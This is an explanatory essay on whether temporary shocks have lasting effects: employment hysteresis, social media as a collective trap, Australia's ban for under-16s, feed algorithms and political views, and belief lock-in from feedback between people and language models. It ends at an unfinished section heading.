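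This effect is permanent but has no threshold. The transition curve lies along the 45-degree line, so every level of employment is a steady state. An unexpected boom of the same size would bring the ten workers back. Macroeconomists still call this hysteresis, a looser use of the word than in the hostile-posting example.

Even a little concern for the unemployed would turn the permanent effect into a slow recovery. A slow recovery is very hard to distinguish from no recovery in a few decades of data.

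*Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (Yagan, 2019) uses American tax records to follow similar workers who lived in different places before the recession of 2007–2009. For each additional percentage point that unemployment rose in their local area, workers were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015. Local unemployment rates had recovered by then, but those rates leave out people who have stopped looking for work. The effect was larger for older and lower-paid workers.

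The damage therefore outlasted the recession by at least six years. But much of it could be lasting harm to particular people, such as a 58-year-old who lost a job and never found another. That harm stops lowering the working-age employment rate once those workers reach retirement age, unless joblessness also spreads to younger people. Brad Hershbein and Bryan Stuart found in *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions* (2024) that the places hit hardest by earlier American recessions also had lower employment rates for years afterward. Nationally, though, the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job had returned to its 2007 level by early 2020.

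*Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023), a review of the wider evidence, concludes that recessions often cause permanent losses of output and that governments should act more forcefully to prevent them. Blanchard's own review, *Should We Reject the Natural Rate Hypothesis?* (2018), is more cautious. He judged the evidence for lasting effects on unemployment suggestive but not conclusive, and advised policymakers to keep as their starting point the standard view that unemployment eventually returns to a level that monetary policy does not affect.

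Slow recovery is the safer reading of the American evidence. Europe's high unemployment of the 1980s lasted longer and looks more like a trap. But it eventually fell too, and governments changed their labor laws and benefits in the meantime. A second equilibrium would require a threshold, such as a depth of recession beyond which a region stops recovering, and none of these studies identifies one.

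## Are people trapped on social media they would rather did not exist?

Economists can ask people whether they would give up social media if everyone else did, and measure the answers in money, which is no longer possible for the Russian firms that used barter in the 1990s. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that American students wanted to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram if other students stayed. But on average, they would have paid to shut the apps down for everyone taking part in the study at their university, including themselves.

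### How an app can harm people who do not use it

When a student's friends make their plans on a free app, staying off it means missing out, and this gets worse as more friends join. The student may therefore choose to use the app even if they would be better off if it didn't exist. Economists usually assume that a product has no effect on people who don't use it, which would rule this out.

Suppose a student would be happiest if a social media app did not exist, and call her well-being in that case zero. When she and all her friends use the app, she is at −20, because it takes up her evenings. If her friends used it and she did not, she would be at −70, so she joins. A researcher who asked how much she would need to be paid to quit would hear "50" and might conclude that the app benefits her by that amount, although she is 20 worse off than if nobody had it.

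Let u(1, X) be a person's well-being when she and a share X of other people use the app, and u(0, X) her well-being when they use it and she doesn't. The payment she needs to quit alone measures u(1, X) − u(0, X). The app's existence is worth u(1, X) − u(0, 0) to her. Bursztyn and colleagues call her situation a "product market trap" if the first quantity is positive and the second is negative, which can happen only if other people's use harms non-users. The definition doesn't require a second stable state, so a product market trap isn't necessarily a trap in the stricter sense that applies to poverty or corruption.

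### Three offers

Bursztyn and colleagues recruited students through an online panel in the summer of 2023. Their main samples were 371 TikTok users, 336 students who did not use TikTok, 235 Instagram users and 25 students who did not use Instagram. The average age was 21, and about two-thirds were women. Another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps, where missing out should matter much less.

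Each user made three sets of choices about deactivating an account for four weeks:

1. How much money would you need to deactivate alone?
2. How much would you need if the researchers also asked every other participating student at your university to deactivate for pay?
3. Would you rather deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including your own, or leave things as they are? How much money would you give up, or need, for the shutdown?

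A computer would draw a payment at random, and a selected student would receive it only if it was above the amount they had asked for. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate, since asking for more could only make them miss a good offer. In the third set, the researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss, so participants would think mainly about themselves.

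| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Average payment when others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Average value to users of a shutdown for all | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 | Would need $17 |
| Users who would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% | 5% |
| All respondents who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% | 5% |

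Even with no payment, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred the shutdown. Non-users were willing to pay an average of $65 to shut down TikTok and $39 to shut down Instagram, more than users were. This is the most direct evidence of harm to non-users, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

The researchers also asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

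### How far to trust the numbers

The case is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Students valued TikTok at −$24 on average, give or take $10. Their average for Instagram was −$6, but individual valuations varied so widely that the margin of error is about $14, so the true average could well be positive.

The measured share of trapped users also depends on the question. Among TikTok users, 60% preferred a month-long campus shutdown, but only 33% preferred a world without the app. Among Instagram users, 46% preferred the shutdown and 57% preferred a world without the app. The two scenarios are different, but gaps this large are a reason not to treat any one figure as the share of trapped users.

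Map apps raise a more serious problem, because their value also fell, by $32, when the question changed from quitting alone to a shutdown for everyone. The researchers suggest that some students may dislike large technology companies or other people's phone use. If the same attitudes lowered the Instagram answers by the same amount, only $21 of Instagram's $53 fall is specific to social media. Without the other $32, Instagram's existence would be worth about +$26 to the average user, and TikTok's about +$8. This adjustment is probably too large, because annoyance at other people's phones is a real harm. Bursztyn and colleagues also correctly note that maps still had a positive value, so their questions do not automatically produce negative answers. Still, the safer conclusion is that other people's use makes these apps much less beneficial than they seem, not that the average user would be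 better off without them.

No shutdown took place. The researchers had said they would run one only at a university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, and they did not reach that level anywhere. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of a shutdown at 45% on average, so they seem to have taken the question seriously.

The participants were not typical even of students. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Weighting the two groups by size still gives about 47%, but both groups are young and use social media heavily. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues acknowledge in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), that older adults may worry less about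 missing out and may use the platforms more for information and entertainment.

### Would people stay away if everyone left?

The second offer is the most informative. If students wanted to leave once their peers had left, they would need no payment to do so, but the average TikTok user still wanted $39. Combining the three averages gives a rough value for each situation, compared with a campus where nobody uses the app.

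| Situation on campus | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Only you use it | +$39 | +$37 |
| Everyone uses it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone except you uses it | −$79 | −$53 |

The average user is better off using the app whatever others do. Using it is worth $39 rather than $0 if nobody else does, and −$24 rather than −$79 if everyone else does. Yet the average user is worse off when everyone uses it (−$24) than when nobody does ($0). This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for everyone to use the app. If a university shut TikTok down for a month, the average student would want to return afterward, even if everyone else was still off it. Keeping students off TikTok would therefore require a rule that stayed in force.

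In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues described the situation as a coordination failure, which would suggest that people could solve it by agreeing to leave together. In the later version, they warn that a way to coordinate may not be enough, and they leave open whether people would stay away after deactivating their accounts together.

Averages hide the users who would quit without payment if others quit with them. Only 8% of TikTok users would quit alone without payment, but about 28% would if their peers were asked to quit too. For Instagram, the shares are 14% and 31%. So nearly a fifth of users seem to stay only because others do, as in a true trap. A group of friends who all felt this way could leave together and have no reason to go back.

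How many people leave an app also affects whether they stay away. In the experiment, the apps would have kept running outside the university, and much of what students watch on TikTok comes from strangers. An app that nobody else used would be worth almost nothing, so the +$39 must shrink as more people leave. A whole country's exit might therefore last even if a university's would not. To find out, researchers would have to shut down an app for a large group, restore access, and count how many people came back.

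### The network or the algorithm?

The experiment measured the effect of other users but did not vary the ranking algorithm, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from engagement optimization. Asking peers to quit lowered the app's value to users by 29% for TikTok and 21% for Instagram. This drop is an effect of the network, although an algorithm may have helped build the network.

Users seem to stay on TikTok and Instagram for different reasons. Among TikTok users who would prefer a world without it, 33% mentioned addiction and 31% entertainment, compared with 11% and 21% for Instagram. TikTok relies more on its algorithm to find videos, while Instagram relies more on existing social ties. The feed itself may therefore be a larger part of the problem on TikTok, while the fear of missing out may be a larger part on Instagram. However, these percentages come from only about 120 to 130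 people per platform.

Products can harm non-users without any algorithm. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44% of people who owned products from a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without that brand. Among iPhone owners, 91% would prefer a new model every other year rather than every year.

Optimization could still make the harm worse. According to the policy brief, a company can attract users by making non-users worse off, without improving its product. For example, people without an account can't read comments on TikTok or full threads on X. A feed or notification system tuned for return visits might also learn to favor whatever people most fear missing. Repeating the three offers with some students on a chronological feed would show whether ranking has this effect.

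### Australia's ban for under-16s

In December 2025, Australia became the first country to ban children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Because the ban covers a whole age group at once, it could in principle let teenagers leave together, as many of the students wanted. Parents cannot opt out on a child's behalf, but online games and messaging services such as WhatsApp are exempt, according to BFI's research brief *Why Bans Fail* (2026). Platforms that fail to keep children off face fines, but children who break the rules face no penalty.

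Platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts by June 2026, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026), but most children kept using social media. The best figures come from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which is following more than 4,000 people for two years. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% between December and March, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones.

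Courtney Barnes and colleagues at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months into it, and found similar results. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. About 15–19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and 9–29% used someone else's. Many did not need to, since 68% of those aged 14 and 15 still used their own accounts.

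Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. If use would otherwise have risen among 14- and 15-year-olds too, the ban reduced their use somewhat more than the small fall suggests. The figures are self-reported, though, and some young people may not want to admit to breaking a rule.

There is little sign so far that many children have moved to other services. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest and that their use of AI chatbots showed no statistically significant change. This is unsurprising because most children had not left the old services. If enforcement improves, games and messaging apps are the obvious places to look for a shift.

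### A tipping point that nobody has reached

Some of the same economists looked at why so few teenagers complied. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 746 Australian teenagers four months after the ban began. About one in four of those aged 14 and 15 were complying. Most of the banned teenagers believed that their peers were still using the platforms, and they gave social reasons for staying. They said that roughly two-thirds of their peers would have to stop before they would stop themselves. They also saw those who complied as less popular, so the most influential teenagers tended to remain online. The researchers expect compliance to fall rather than rise. (Bursztyn also founded and runs Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that bans need something extra.)

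If these answers are accurate, Australian teenagers may be in a trap with two stable states, one in which few comply and another in which nearly everyone does. But the tipping point depends on how their requirements are spread, not just on the average of two-thirds. If every teenager needed exactly two-thirds of others to comply, compliance would rise by itself once it passed 67%. If their requirements were instead spread evenly between 33% and 100%, the average would be the same, but 90% compliance would be enough for only 85% of them, so compliance would drop to 85% and keep falling. Keeping compliance at any level short of 100% would then take constant enforcement.

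Australia's experience cannot yet distinguish these cases, because compliance has never come near two-thirds. A law with weak age checks did not produce a collective exit, so it is still unknown whether one would work. The government has announced plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. If that raises compliance, useful evidence will come from schools or towns where most teenagers have left social media. If there is a second stable state, compliance there should hold up even where enforcement is lax; otherwise, it should slip.

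### School phone bans

Schools can enforce a collective break from social media more easily than a national regulator can, because teachers can see who has a phone. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones in schools, according to the policy brief. A pupil who is offline during school hours misses little, since classmates are offline too.

The break from phones at school does not seem to carry over into the rest of the day. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Victoria Goodyear and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 English secondary schools. Pupils at schools with strict policies used their phones less during school hours, but their total use was no lower and their mental well-being no better. The schools chose their own policies, so other differences between them could have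 hidden an effect.

Phone bans may be worthwhile for other reasons. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (2025), David Figlio and Umut Özek found that test scores in a large Florida school district improved in the second year of a ban, after a temporary rise in suspensions. But a ban during school hours doesn't change pupils' expectation that their friends will be online after school.

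## Do engagement-optimized feeds change politics in ways that outlast them?

A feed can change people's political views in less than two months, and turning off its algorithm does not necessarily change them back. The best evidence comes from X (formerly Twitter), where turning the algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right, while turning it off for other users had no measurable effect. No experiment has tested whether such changes last for years or can keep a whole society in a bad equilibrium.

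### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which reordered those posts and added others. That summer, Gauthier and colleagues recruited 4,965 active American users and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. So some people turned the algorithm on, some turned it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

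The algorithm favored posts with high engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations accounted for 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological feed, while political activists accounted for 27.3% and 21.5%, respectively.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Turned algorithm off |
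|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who turned the algorithm on came to resemble its long-standing users politically, and those who turned it off still resembled them. On an index of all the political attitudes, turning it on moved users 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Turning it off moved users 0.02 standard deviations, also to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.04. These results rule out a full reversal within seven weeks and make even a one-third reversal unlikely.

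The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The rightward shift in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. The shift may also level off quickly, because long-standing users of the algorithm were not well to the right of people who had used it for seven weeks, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

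It is less clear how much of the rightward tilt comes from engagement optimization. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, says in T-invariant's *Social Networks* (2026) that the experiment cannot separate the effect of optimization from that of deliberate choices by X's owner, Elon Musk. But the tilt existed before he bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared accounts with personalized feeds to a control group of nearly 2 million accounts without them, and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

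### Can followed accounts explain the difference?

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because of the accounts people follow. Some users followed conservative activists the algorithm had shown them, and a chronological feed shows posts from everyone a user follows. The researchers found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had never turned it on. Those who had turned it on would have kept seeing more conservative posts if they had switched back.

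The feeds of long-standing users fit this account. Turning the algorithm off gave them more posts from news organizations but did not significantly reduce conservative content. Their views may have stayed the same because much of what they read stayed the same. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people can keep seeing similar content after an algorithm is turned off than that their opinions would last if that content changed.

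However, following conservative accounts probably explains only part of the shift. The share of users who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, a difference of about ten people among the 556 whose accounts the researchers could check. Views on Trump and Ukraine shifted by more than that. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added others, but these additions would have to explain much of the shift for following to explain all of it.

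A second problem is that the experiment measured the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off in different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand may be easier to influence. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The simplest way to settle this would be to put people on the algorithm for seven weeks, return half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone a year later. Restoring the old list of followed accounts for some of those who returned would show whether changes to that list keep their views in place.

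### Hysteresis in a person is not a trap in a society

If the asymmetry is real, it is evidence of hysteresis in individuals, since restoring the old feed did not restore the old views. Zhuravskaya says in the interview that the researchers cannot tell how long the effect lasts, although T-invariant calls the shift irreversible in its headline.

It could be slow, reversible drift, since people unfollow accounts and accounts go quiet. Seven weeks is too short to tell.

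Even a permanent effect on individuals would not be a societal trap, because each user has a separate list of followed accounts. Nothing in the X experiment suggests that one user's list sustains another user's views. Someone who joined after X had abolished the algorithm would start with an empty list, so the effect would disappear as old users left. In Tirole's model of group reputation, by contrast, newcomers inherit the group's bad reputation.

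The effect could spread beyond the algorithm's users if it changed what everyone sees. Activists who gain followers may post more and attract imitators, and newsrooms that lose readers may cut staff. Even people who had never used the algorithm would then have a different set of accounts to choose from. This would be a trap only if the larger group of activists attracted enough new followers to sustain itself without the algorithm.

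### What happens when hostile posts disappear?

The X experiment compared two whole feeds, which differ in many ways at once. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) looked specifically at hostility, comparing what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what a chronological feed would have shown them. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse. Users also did not prefer the political posts it chose. The study audited content, so it cannot show whether anyone's attitudes changed, let alone whether a change lasted.

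*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) did measure attitudes. The experiment involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which scored political posts on eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added more of them.

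On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees among people who saw about 91% fewer hostile posts and cooled by 2.5 degrees among people who saw 23% more. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that changes of this size normally take about three years in the United States. But the margins of error are almost as large as the effects, so the true changes could be close to zero or nearly twice these estimates.

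These people had been using X's algorithm all along, yet their feelings improved within a week of seeing less hostility, so they were not completely trapped. Turning off the whole algorithm did not improve users' feelings in the 2023 experiment, perhaps because a chronological feed still contains many hostile posts.

The researchers took their last measurement the day after the reranking ended, so they don't know whether the warmer feelings toward the other party lasted once people returned to their ordinary feeds. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello told Scientific American that the effects might dissipate or compound over time. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling no longer appeared in the final survey. If feelings toward the other party also depend on the current feed, reranking would work only while a platform kept it running.

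That might not cost the platform much money. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, or in how often people liked and reposted. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which tested the method earlier on a fixed set of posts, also found less partisan animosity and no drop in time spent on the site. But a week is too short to show whether users would gradually move to a livelier competitor, and small losses matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Reranking can also have other drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but possibly also fewer views from the other side.

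### Perceptions change before behavior

For hostile posting to become a self-reinforcing trap, people who see more hostility would have to post more of it themselves. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed maximized engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the reach of toxic posts and of the most prolific users.

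Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their own posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly.

So the experiment found the first step of a possible loop but not the rest. People who think others tolerate hostility have less reason to hold back their own, and if enough of them stopped holding back, the false belief would become true. That did not happen during the eight weeks of the experiment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did change users' behavior by hiding toxic posts, so exposure probably matters somewhat, but neither study found the steep response that a trap requires. Brady's participants were also a small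 minority of Bluesky's users, perhaps too few to shift a norm.

Users of the feed that limited toxic posts had a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the account of the study does not cover what happened after the feeds ended.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

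Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence suggested that feeds had little political effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but, as Gauthier and colleagues note, their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments that showed users fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

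Meta's 2020 results could mean either that its algorithm never affected users' politics or that it had already had its effect. The users had spent years with the algorithm, and the researchers had no comparable group of people starting to use it. Many people concluded that the algorithms were politically harmless, but the X experiment suggests a different reading, because turning the algorithm off had no effect there either.

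Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that promoted less misinformation than usual. The original researchers had no control over those measures. This criticism limits what the study can show about Facebook's ordinary feed, but it does not show that the ordinary feed would have had a large effect.

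Leaving a platform seems to affect people's politics more than changing its feed does. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. When people deactivated it before the 2020 election, support for Trump fell slightly, but the drop did not meet the researchers' own standard of significance. Deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, so these results fit the explanation that followed accounts preserve the algorithm's influence.

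### How a divided legislature could stay divided

The clearest account of how polarization could outlast its cause on a larger scale is a simulation. The legislature that Macy and colleagues modeled has two parties of 50 members, who start with random positions on ten issues. Members repeatedly meet and either move closer together or further apart, depending on the distance between them:

distance = β × (party difference) + (1 − β) × (issue difference).

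The party difference is 0 within a party and 1 between parties, and the issue difference runs from 0 to 1. The weight β measures how much party labels matter. The chance that a member moves closer to a colleague is

1 / (1 + exp(10 × (distance − (1 − α)))),

where α is intolerance of disagreement. When α is 0.3, members are more likely to move apart than together once the distance exceeds 0.7.

Suppose party labels matter as much as issues do (β = 0.5), and two members of different parties have an issue difference of 0.2. The distance between them is 0.6, so they move closer in 73% of meetings. In the other 27% they move apart, and these meetings can have a larger effect, because a member who moves away heads toward the extreme, while one who moves closer covers only part of a small gap. The parties therefore drift apart, and once their issue difference reaches 0.9, members of different parties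 move closer in only 8% of meetings.

Now suppose that party labels stop mattering (β = 0). If the issue difference were still 0.2, members would move closer in 99% of meetings. At 0.9, they do so in only 12%, because the parties now disagree about nearly everything. The division that party loyalty caused therefore persists without it.

In the simulations, polarization could be reversed when intolerance was 0.1, but only if party labels became much less important than they were when polarization began. When intolerance was 0.3, polarization continued even after labels lost all importance. Macy and colleagues also added a common threat, such as a pandemic, as an eleventh issue on which everyone initially agreed. A serious enough threat reunited the parties, while a minor one became another issue that divided them. For threats in between, the outcome depended partly on chance, and at one level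 of extremism, identical legislatures were equally likely to unite or split further.

A feed could be the temporary cause if it made members less tolerant for a few years, but the model doesn't include one. It describes a small group whose members all influence one another, not millions of voters, and like Araújo's model it relies on repulsion between people who disagree. Macy and colleagues see a similar pattern in the American response to Covid-19, when masks became a partisan symbol, but a country with only one steady state, a highly polarized one, could have responded the same way.

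### Countries where polarization fell

If social media reliably pushed countries past such a threshold, polarization should have risen in most places where people use it. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tracked dislike between parties in 12 wealthy democracies over about four decades. Dislike rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries, including France and Canada, and fell in the remaining six, including Germany, Sweden and Japan.

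Internet use grew rapidly in all 12 countries, so it cannot by itself explain the American rise. Something about American parties, media or society must matter too. A threshold could explain the difference, since the same growth in internet use might move a country that is already close to the threshold past it without doing the same to others. But ordinary differences between countries, such as their electoral systems and party histories, explain it just as well.

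The countries where polarization fell may never have passed a threshold, so they don't prove that a society can recover after passing one. Long-run trends can also hide a recent rise, and these mostly cover years before engagement-ranked feeds. A better test of Macy and colleagues' model would be a country that became as polarized as the United States, and where the cause of the polarization then disappeared. If hostility subsided there without further effort, that would be evidence against a trap. Several such countries would be better than one, since a single country might have recovered because of a war, a new party or a change in the voting system.

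### What experiments on individuals miss

All these feed experiments compare people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds did not, so they cannot detect anything that affects both groups equally. Suppose engagement ranking leads politicians to attack each other more, which raises everyone's hostility by 10 points, while a person's own feed adds another 2. An experiment would find an effect of only 2 points, because both groups hear the same politicians.

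Politicians have an incentive to attack. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that, in an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts from news media and members of Congress, people shared posts about the opposing side twice as often as posts about their own. Some evidence suggests that parties respond to such incentives. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that, according to an internal Facebook document, one Polish party had gone from 50% negative posts to 80% because of a change to the ranking algorithm. These figures are one party's own estimate, and they don't show whether the party would become more positive again if the algorithm changed back, which it might not do if its rivals were still attacking it.

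News organizations may be slower to recover from X's algorithm, which more than halved their share of the feed. An outlet that loses its audience may close, and switching back to a chronological feed would not restore its reporting. The algorithm's effects also reach people who never use X. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra points out that only about 21% of American adults say they use X, but journalists and politicians carry what they see there into newspapers and parliamentary debates.

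*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates some of these wider effects. In its model, a chronological feed reduces users' engagement but spreads it more evenly across the leading accounts they already follow. That could weaken the advantage of the most provocative politicians. But the model does not let politicians change what they post in response, so it cannot show whether their old posting habits would outlast the engagement-optimized feed.

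Measuring that response would require changing the feed for a whole political community. A platform could switch countries or regions to a ranking that promotes less hostile content at different times, keep it in place through at least one election, and then restore the old ranking in some of them. Researchers would track what politicians post, what newsrooms publish, what people consider acceptable and what voters think. Surveying only voters would miss lasting changes in how parties behave, since voters' views might recover within months while a party kept attacking its opponents for years.

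## Can language models lock in beliefs or erode shared knowledge?

A feed selects from what people have written, while a language model trains on people's writing and generates new text. This can create a loop in which people's writing and ratings train a model, the model's answers influence what people think and write, and the next model trains on the result. The loop is a form of performative prediction, because the model changes the data that later models learn from. Researchers worry that it could leave people stuck with the same false beliefs, or that people could stop producing the knowledge that they and the models both need.

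### How a shared adviser could lock in a mistake

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define lock-in as a state in which some ideas, values or beliefs become and stay dominant while alternatives fade or vanish. They predict that the feedback loop between people and language models will eventually lock in false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly shift. In their mathematical model, this requires both feedback and too much trust.

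The people in the model try to estimate an unknown number. Each takes a noisy measurement every round, so the average of their own measurements slowly approaches the truth. They also consult a single AI, which learns from what they all believe. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their overconfidence and passes it on to everyone else.

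Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's answer, where 1 means as much as their own. Beliefs approach the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1,

and otherwise they settle on a false value. Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.11. If each person holds one unit of evidence, the AI counts 100 × 0.11 = 11 units, and each person then takes back 0.11 × 11 = 1.21 units. Old evidence therefore grows by 21% on each trip around the loop, while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so the errors in the earliest measurements end up outweighing everything people learn later. If both weights are 0.09, only 0.81 units come back and the echo fades.

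Qiu and colleagues consider this a weak condition, because with 100 users it requires weights of only about 0.1. But whether it is weak depends on how the AI combines its users' beliefs. If it averages them, so that all 100 people together count as one, λ₁ is 0.01 and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence.

The locked-in state also lasts only as long as people trust the AI, so it isn't strictly a trap. Each person in the model keeps a separate record of their own measurements. If everyone stopped trusting the AI, they would fall back on those records and immediately be nearly right. Real people may be unable to separate what they saw for themselves from what a chatbot told them, which would slow recovery, but the model leaves this out.

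In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that pools people's beliefs. They found that if it updates faster than a certain speed, no way of weighting its training data improves learning across a broad range of situations. Local AIs, each trained on nearby people or on one topic, do improve learning, and replacing them with one global AI makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

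### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", run by the same model, that summarized the group's opinions. The agents' instructions presented this authority as an expert. On all four topics tested, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they started in two camps, and after 200 rounds almost all held the same extreme view.

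This is weak evidence about people, because the agents never received new facts that could have corrected them, and language models do not change their positions as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their positions more often than the participants, but by less each time, and they could not predict which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions. The lock-in simulations did start from real Reddit posts, which answers part of this criticism.

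The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had over a year on a website that offered access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in the users' own messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree.

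They then tested whether the trend in diversity changed when the website switched to a newer version of GPT. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. The trend bent downward at all three switches for which they had data.

Other factors could also have changed the trend. People may use a new version more for the tasks it does better, or it may attract different users. Some people may have divided their work between the cheaper and the more advanced model. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. The study had no access to OpenAI's training data for each version, so it assumes that the new versions had learned from newer human data.

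Qiu and colleagues describe the support for their hypothesis as partial. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's. When they followed the 1% most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant. They say they do not know why the drops occurred. Lower diversity also does not by itself show lock-in, since diversity would also fall if people were converging on the truth. They propose randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

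### Do the effects last after people stop using the model?

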